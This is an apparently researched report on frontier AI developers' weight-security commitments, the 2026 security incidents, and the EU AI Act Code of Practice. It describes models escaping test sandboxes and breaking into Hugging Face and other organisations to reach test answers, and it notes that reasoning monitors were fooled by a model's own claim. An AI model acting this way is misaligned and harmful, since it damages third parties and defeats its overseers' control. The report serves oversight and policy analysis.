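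The standard would not cover the bribed researcher described in the first section, because she has permission to read the file. The policy originally excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion to everyone with access to the weights on 14 May 2025, and activated the standard later that month.

Anthropic says it worries most about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considers more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. This argument is reasonable if an employee sells one copy to a buyer who keeps it private, but it fails if someone posts the copy online, because anyone can then use an unguarded model. RAND's third security level (SL3) does cover employees with real access, so ASL-3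 is a weaker commitment than SL3 on this point despite the similar name.

### Controls on the weights

Anthropic's threat model covers six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins or coercion, cloud systems, attackers who expand limited access, and the final step of getting the data out. Outside partners checked the list, and attackers were hired to look for gaps. Anthropic then added more than 100 controls.

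Some of the standard's controls would hinder the researcher even though the standard excludes her. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but it does not publish the limit. To stretch the theft of the two-terabyte file from 56 hours to 30 days, a developer would have to reduce the transfer rate from 10 megabytes a second to about 0.8.

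Other controls are more conventional. Staff laptops run only approved software, and engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code. Claude helps review routine changes. Decoys on the network alert the security team when an intruder touches them. Cloud companies that host the models must have equivalent protections.

Anthropic describes the bandwidth limits as preliminary and expects to reach a truly restrictive rate only over time. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work. Outsiders don't know how many exceptions there were, so they cannot tell how often the two-person rule, for example, applied. The one staffing target is easier to judge, because Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security work and had 5.2 per cent.

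### Measures against misuse

For the deployment standard, Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, who thought a model could help with a weapon mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past all of a model's safeguards, and doesn't try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

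The main control is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. In May 2025 the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers three other kinds of weapons.

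Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and contractors watch forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. When somebody finds one, an AI model generates many variations on it, and Anthropic uses these to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. Vetted organisations doing legitimate research can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

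Monitoring is harder with business customers whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for these customers that automatically checks for misuse without retaining their data.

By October 2026 Anthropic had also automated much of the search for jailbreaks. It tested its system against three generations of classifiers, using eight questions it had earlier set for human testers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anthropic reports that this took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The company can now repair its classifiers sooner, but an attacker who built a similar system could also search faster.

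### Who signs off

Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months on its threat models, test results, protections and remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the danger anyway.

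An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they keep its secrets.

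At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of one risk assessment. Claude may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent when reviewing an assessment of risks from Claude models.

### How the promises changed

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections |
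| 2.0 | October 2024 | Required results replace lists of specific controls |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard stops covering employees with access to the weights |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and introduces Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust gains power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
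| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all those with ordinary clearance, see the full Risk Reports |

The web page on which Anthropic lists its policies still gave version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

A developer can change a voluntary rule without a regulator's approval. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed tests. That reason may well be sound, but a nuclear operator would have had to persuade the NRC of it before making a similar change.

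Version 3.0 made a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of the rewrite, describes the original policy as a series of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, from May 2025, still described a commitment not to train or deploy such models without those safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. It therefore promises only what it expects to do whatever its rivals do, and lists the rest as recommendations for everyone.

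Anthropic recommends stronger security than the minimum it promises for its own models. It recommends protection roughly at RAND's level 4 for any model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models of that kind, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. ASL-3's scope excludes most of the state attackers that level 4 is meant to stop.

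Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains further security goals, which the company calls public goals and not "hard commitments". The company aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, another point at which it recommends level 4. The most valuable models may therefore arrive before the security work is finished.

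The roadmap also includes a trial of research on networks with no outside connection, similar to the isolated enclaves in the SL5 draft. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, to free staff for more urgent security work. In October it reported a working prototype and said it had broadly met the goal, though it had given little attention to the physical security such a site would need.

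### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Safeguards during development also matter because a model could be stolen before release.

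OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own managers, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy, so readers of either company's documents have to check which one contains a promise before assuming a government could enforce it.

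Google DeepMind links its thresholds to RAND's scale. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, recommends security in line with level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. The company does not promise to adopt the measures on RAND's lists.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
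|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat model? | The company, with outside experts | The company, with outside experts | The company |
| Who approves the plan? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What triggers an update? | A new Risk Report every three to six months, or a much more capable model | A yearly review of the governance framework; new abilities or integrations that increase a model's risk | A yearly review, or evidence that the framework is inadequate |
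| Who checks? | Staff, a yearly procedural reviewer and sometimes outside experts | Staff and outside evaluators | Mostly staff, with some outside testing |

OpenAI's entries on updates and outside evaluators come from a brief news summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The answer to the fifth question, about what happens after a failure, is that for all three companies a broken promise damages only the company's reputation unless a law also applies, because a company can't fine itself or revoke its own licence.

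### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might support the claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet with three smaller claims: the servers have no outside connection, the model cannot change the network settings, and staff would stop the run if either protection failed. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as a network scan, a record of failed escape attempts and a timed drill. A reviewer who rejects one piece of evidence can then see which part of the argument no longer holds.

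In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unfamiliar complications.

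OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model in three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether a model could break out. A central system can stop a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that doesn't include the time it takes somebody to notice a problem. In the theft from the first section, how much of the file the researcher got depended on that detection time.

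These measures mainly address a model that acts against its developer, but keeping a training system off the internet also makes it harder for a thief to reach. Google DeepMind also uses safety cases, and it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate. At both companies, employees both write and accept the safety case, whereas in the nuclear industry an outside regulator can send it back.

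### What outside graders found

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It placed passages on the same subjects side by side without scoring them. Most of the policies included thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection for model weights, safeguards on released models and conditions for halting work. The companies therefore broadly agree on what a policy should cover, though their promises on each subject differ a good deal.

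*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or define the abilities at which they would pause development.

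Those grades assess published documents, so they can underrate a company with excellent but unpublished controls and overrate one that writes well but does little. The *Financial Times* ratings described in the first section concern actual security, but they come from anonymous sources. The framework grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which added reporting and removed a firm promise, so Anthropic's score today could be higher or lower.

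### The case for voluntary plans

A company can change its own rules quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the NRC took seven years to reject one petition and the chemical programme's cyber guidance went unchanged for more than a decade. Developers also employ the people who understand the systems. Anthropic was limiting outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, ten months before the SL5 draft proposed a stricter version.

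Developers also have a commercial reason to guard their weights, since a thief would get an expensively trained model for almost nothing. But this incentive is limited. For example, a control might cost $50 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the control is worth $20 million a year to the developer and $220 million to society. A developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it. The incentive to prevent misuse is weaker still, because strict filters annoy paying customers.

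Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks reputation helps close this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

Anthropic has also delayed a release and restricted internal use of a model without a regulator ordering it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the release in November because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also restricted its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

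### Objections and the companies' replies

Critics object most to Anthropic's power to rewrite its standard and then judge its own compliance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. He concludes that the policy now contains almost no meaningful commitments about releases.

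Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals made none. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concedes that readers could easily have thought the promises were binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic, preferring that the company be honest about its limits rather than make commitments it would not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

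Karnofsky's reply answers the charge of bad faith but supports the critics' main point. If the promises were always revisable, customers and governments should never have relied on them as they would on a licence condition.

Outsiders also cannot check most of what the companies report. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports and the roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. The NRC does the same, but its inspectors can read what the public can't. Anthropic's response is to bring in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, who have what Johnson calls "employee-like access". They could find problems that a reader of the Risk Reports would miss, but they are there because Anthropic invited them. The company's admission in August of "a failure of operational security" followed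 incidents during tests, not a finding by an inspector.

The third objection concerns competition. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can already show strong safety measures and it can't yet match them. It makes no such promise when it is level with a careless rival, which is when the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest. The company replies that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and the November delay is some evidence that it means this. But that delay was only six weeks, and a longer one would be a much stronger test of the policy.

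Anthropic and OpenAI now both ask governments to set common rules. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the companies that run and use their models, to secure the systems they control. If a law required level 4 protection from every developer, Anthropic's stated reason for not promising it alone would no longer apply.

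## Security incidents at AI developers in 2026

The security plans that frontier AI developers publish mostly describe an outsider trying to copy a model's weights, but most of the attackers who came to light in 2026 did something else. One group used a model without permission, and rival companies allegedly collected a model's answers in bulk. In several cases, the developer's own model broke into other organisations' systems during a test.

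### No confirmed theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. It presumably does not count the leaks at Meta and Mistral, in which people with legitimate copies of the weights shared them.

None of the 2026 incidents described here was a confirmed theft of weights. In one, researchers at the group Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They saw data from sales, human resources and IT, including pay details and staff messages. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary from October, reports that Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before the researchers told it, and closed the access the same day. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach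 the weights or source code. If that is correct, the weights were better protected than the systems they entered, as Anthropic had planned.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected companies because the model was so good at hacking. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing an unnamed person and documents.

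The group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had used the model regularly but not for cyber security. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment or of any effect on Anthropic's core systems.

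The group reached the running model but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. The two-person rule and the limits on outgoing data would not have helped, because nobody tried to copy the weights. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, a later model that runs without safeguards against cyber misuse.

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

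Developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training models on Claude's answers, in breach of its terms of service. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

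Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, and found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach in that time. A usage limit on each account would therefore have missed the campaign, so Anthropic has to look for many accounts asking similar questions.

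To counter distillation, Anthropic has built classifiers, tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers used most, and started sharing warning signs with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Distillation was still a problem in September, when Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of it, according to the news site WDEZ. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put Alibaba's share at 151 million queries, about five times the June figure, though the newer figure may cover a longer period.

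US agencies made similar accusations that month. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six companies and dates the activity to late 2024 or earlier. It lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets, and advises developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation.

Chen and Zhang (2026) published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says the accusations are meant to hold China back and that the whole industry uses distillation. His second point is true but does not answer the charge about fake accounts. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the developers hold the account records.

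If the accusations are right, developers should stop relying on RAND's 2024 judgement that distillation was a poor method for everyone except the strongest states.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had carried out the attack.

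OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and used login details that others had left exposed online. They were looking for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

The models ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

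OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in training gain internet access, and an internal team notices some of this activity at about that time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that models have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
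| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The June alert worked, and staff correctly traced it to a test. They probably let the test continue because they thought the model was just behaving oddly. If a person had done the same thing, they might have treated it as an intrusion. A threat model that listed the company's own models as possible attackers could have given staff a reason to stop the test.

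The models reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came eleven days later. At 10 megabytes a second, the rate in the first section's example, a thief could have copied the two-terabyte file more than four times in that time.

OpenAI stopped the test, blocked outgoing connections from its research environment, and removed the software through which the models had escaped. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term plan includes automated attacks on its own defences, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents.

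Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring had detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. But when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safeguards against misuse blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. This slowed Hugging Face's response to attackers running without such safeguards, and its staff used a downloadable Chinese model instead.

### Anthropic's four incidents

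OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, except one it could not reach, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

In each case an outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment, and both companies wrongly thought it had no internet connection. Claude models reached real organisations and broke in using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, a model got into a database and extracted several hundred rows of real data. Another model obtained a security company's credentials, and a third broke into a company's online application. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

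In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it on 10 September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because it had told the models they had no internet access and the models had written that the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

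In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the figure for two newer models was about 30 per cent. Training seems to have reduced the problem but not removed it.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks and added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and records.

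Other developers have had similar incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites news reports that a Google model hacked three companies and a Meta model hacked another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

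### How the incidents compare with the threat models

The table compares these events with the developers' published plans, mainly Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developers may have had fuller private threat models.

| Event | What the attacker reached | Who found it | Was it in the published threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview access | A restricted model, but not its weights | A source told Bloomberg; whether Anthropic already knew is unclear | **Partly covered.** Anthropic listed suppliers as a route to the weights, but the group only used the model |
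| Distillation of Claude | Millions of answers | Anthropic | **Absent.** The six routes in the ASL-3 standard lead to the weights |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Another company's production systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | **Partly covered.** OpenAI assessed models for dangerous abilities, but required safeguards during development only at its Critical threshold |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, months later in some cases | **Partly covered.** The ASL-3 standard lists only human attackers. From April 2026 Anthropic also described how it monitored its own coding agents, but that work missed tests run with partners |
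| Cathedral's access to Anthropic | Business data | Anthropic and the researchers | **Covered.** The ASL-3 standard includes small outside groups that expand limited access |

RAND had listed distillation as an attack vector in 2024, so Anthropic could have included it. But the ASL-3 security standard was only meant to protect weights, and there is no evidence from these events that anyone took them. The weakness was the standard's scope, so a regulator that checked only whether Anthropic met the standard could have found full compliance in a year when Anthropic's models broke into several organisations.

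### Contractors as a weak point

Contractors were involved in both the Mythos access and all four of Anthropic's test incidents. Outside testers often get a model before its release, with fewer safeguards, and run it on systems that the developer doesn't control. An attacker who can't break into the developer's systems may find a tester's easier to breach, and a tester's mistake can let the model out.

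Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before each test. The tester should also check beforehand whether the model can escape the environment, make sure the task has a solution, state which targets are off limits, and monitor the run as it happens. The rule about solutions matters because a model that can't complete a task may look for a way round it, as OpenAI's models did.

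These practices depend on agreements between Anthropic and its partners, so outsiders can't tell how well partners follow them. The car regulation requires carmakers to show the authority how they manage risks from suppliers, and an AI regulator could ask developers to do the same.

Using fewer outside testers would reduce the exposure, but developers would then assess more of their own work. A developer could instead host testers on its own servers. That would leave fewer environments to secure, but the testers would depend on the company they are assessing.

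### The model as an attacker

The ASL-3 standard does not require protection against the few non-state groups that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. OpenAI's models found and used such flaws during a test. A developer that trains a similar model therefore has a potential attacker on its own servers with some of those groups' abilities, even if its security plan excludes such attackers.

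Besides escaping, OpenAI's models gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud systems on 19 July, along with tokens for the service that stores its secrets. The SL5 draft relies largely on defences against states to counter this kind of threat, and those defences would have been relevant here. But a model starts inside the network, as an employee does, so the developer also has to limit what each model can reach.

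The companies point out that they deliberately removed safeguards for these tests. OpenAI found that, in some tests, its models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic found that the classifiers on a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These findings are reassuring about ordinary customers, but not about someone who steals a model, because the thief would run it without the classifiers.

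Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. A security plan should therefore not depend on a model's own account of what it is doing.

Anthropic now identifies attacks by its own models as a risk, alongside theft of weights. OpenAI advises all organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

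### Incidents that nobody has found

This count includes only incidents that were detected and disclosed. Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months, and the company might not have looked for it if OpenAI had said nothing. A developer that reports no incidents may have better security or may have searched less, so the count can't show which company is safest.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence for the same reason, and a foreign intelligence service would want to keep a successful theft secret. Anthropic searched 481 million records for internet access by its own models, so the search could not have ruled out a theft by somebody else.

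## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Developers decided how much to tell the public about the incidents of 2026, but they have less freedom to decide how much to tell the regulator in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand a developer's security documents, test its models and fine it. Developers still write their own threat models and security plans under the EU AI Act, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can now ask to see them and object if they are inadequate.

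### The duty in Article 55

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and places extra duties on the developers of models with "systemic risk". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under the template, developers always assess four of them: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carried systemic risk.

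Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must also give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cyber security. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

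The article doesn't define "adequate". For the details, most of the developers concerned rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that helps them show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55.

### Which attackers to stop

Under the Code of Practice, a developer must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects based on its models' current and likely future capabilities. A frontier AI developer could hardly deny that it expects attacks from foreign intelligence services. But the developer chooses how capable an attacker to plan for, because the Code, unlike RAND's scale, doesn't set a minimum for the attacker's budget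 or team size.

The bribed researcher from the first section is an insider, so she seems to belong in the Security Goal, although Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes her. The AI Office may have to decide whether the Code allows a similar exclusion. Anthropic's own Security Goal may be broader than its voluntary standard.

The developer must then adopt the protections in the Code's fourth appendix. It can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, but must explain why they do. METR's template gives examples of what developers need: encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored staff access, and measures against insiders. The appendix also provides for security reviews by an independent outside party. A developer may introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable.

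METR's template also shows how a developer might specify the missing attacker. In it, a model counts as dangerous once it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The hypothetical company promises to reach RAND's level 3 before it develops such a model, so that the weights are protected as soon as they exist. METR does not present the template as a recommendation and warns that the protections in it may be too weak for the risks.

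The Code's security commitment covers unauthorised access and release as well as theft, so it is broader than ASL-3's security standard, which protects only the weights. It would cover the incident in which people used Mythos Preview without permission but copied nothing, and arguably distillation through fake accounts.

One large exemption lets a developer skip these protections for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible if the downloadable model is better at everything, since a thief would gain nothing. But exempting a model that is weaker overall yet better at, say, designing pathogens would be a mistake, so the AI Office should compare dangerous abilities one by one.

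Otherwise the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It still applies if the developer withdraws a model from sale but keeps the weights on a server.

### The Framework and the Model Report

The Code of Practice requires two main documents. The Framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and a Model Report applies this to a particular model. The car regulation similarly has separate approvals for the company and the vehicle type, but the AI Office doesn't approve either document.

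In the Framework, the developer divides each risk into tiers, sets out the protections needed at each tier, and names who is responsible for them. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. AI developers need this forecast because some protections take years to build, while models can become more dangerous every few months. Nuclear plants and chemical warehouses don't change that quickly, so they have little need for one. A developer that expects to need RAND's level 4 in 18 months should already be working on it.

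In the Model Report, the developer must justify its decision that the model's risks are acceptable, including its margin for error, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, the developer might argue that a monitor catches 96 per cent of attempts to split up a request for help with a cyberattack, and that anything below 95 per cent would be unacceptable. If customers find a trick that cuts the rate to 90 per cent, the developer must update the report.

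Several other requirements make the report harder to manipulate. The developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it can't show only favorable ones. It must also compare the risks with its protections in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The second case is closer to what a thief would have. Finally, it must provide any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality.

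The developer must list all its security protections and explain how they meet the Security Goal. It must also explain how far they match relevant standards and guidance, such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the Code cites as an example. A developer that merely called its protections "generally aligned" with the RAND report would therefore invite further questions.

The company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Code recommends that a board committee oversee risk and that the executive who monitors risk not also run research or products.

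### Deadlines and updates

| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Confirm its Framework | Within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| It confirms or updates the Framework | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Five business days |
| It releases a model | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office accepts its good faith |
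| It changes a released model in a way that undermines the report | Reassess the risks and update the report | Before the change reaches customers |
| Something else undermines the report | Update the report | Within a reasonable time |
| Nothing has prompted an update | Update the reports on its most capable models | Every six months, with some exceptions |
| A year passes after a model's release | Review the Framework, and whether the company has followed it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt either |

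New tools, further training and extra computing power for a running model can all require an update to the report. Here too, the developer is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to require one.

The Code of Practice also treats near misses and incidents involving similar models at other companies as possible reasons for a review. The break-in at Hugging Face might therefore require every signatory with a comparable model to check, as Anthropic did, whether its own tests could go wrong in the same way.

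*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarizes the rules on incidents. Reporting deadlines depend on severity, and a developer has two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure. It must keep its incident reports for at least five years and its other safety records for at least ten. Developers must also collect relevant information before anything goes wrong, because they may have lost or overwritten it by the time they notice an incident. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth test incident only by searching old records.

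The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to reduce risk.

### What signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed it.

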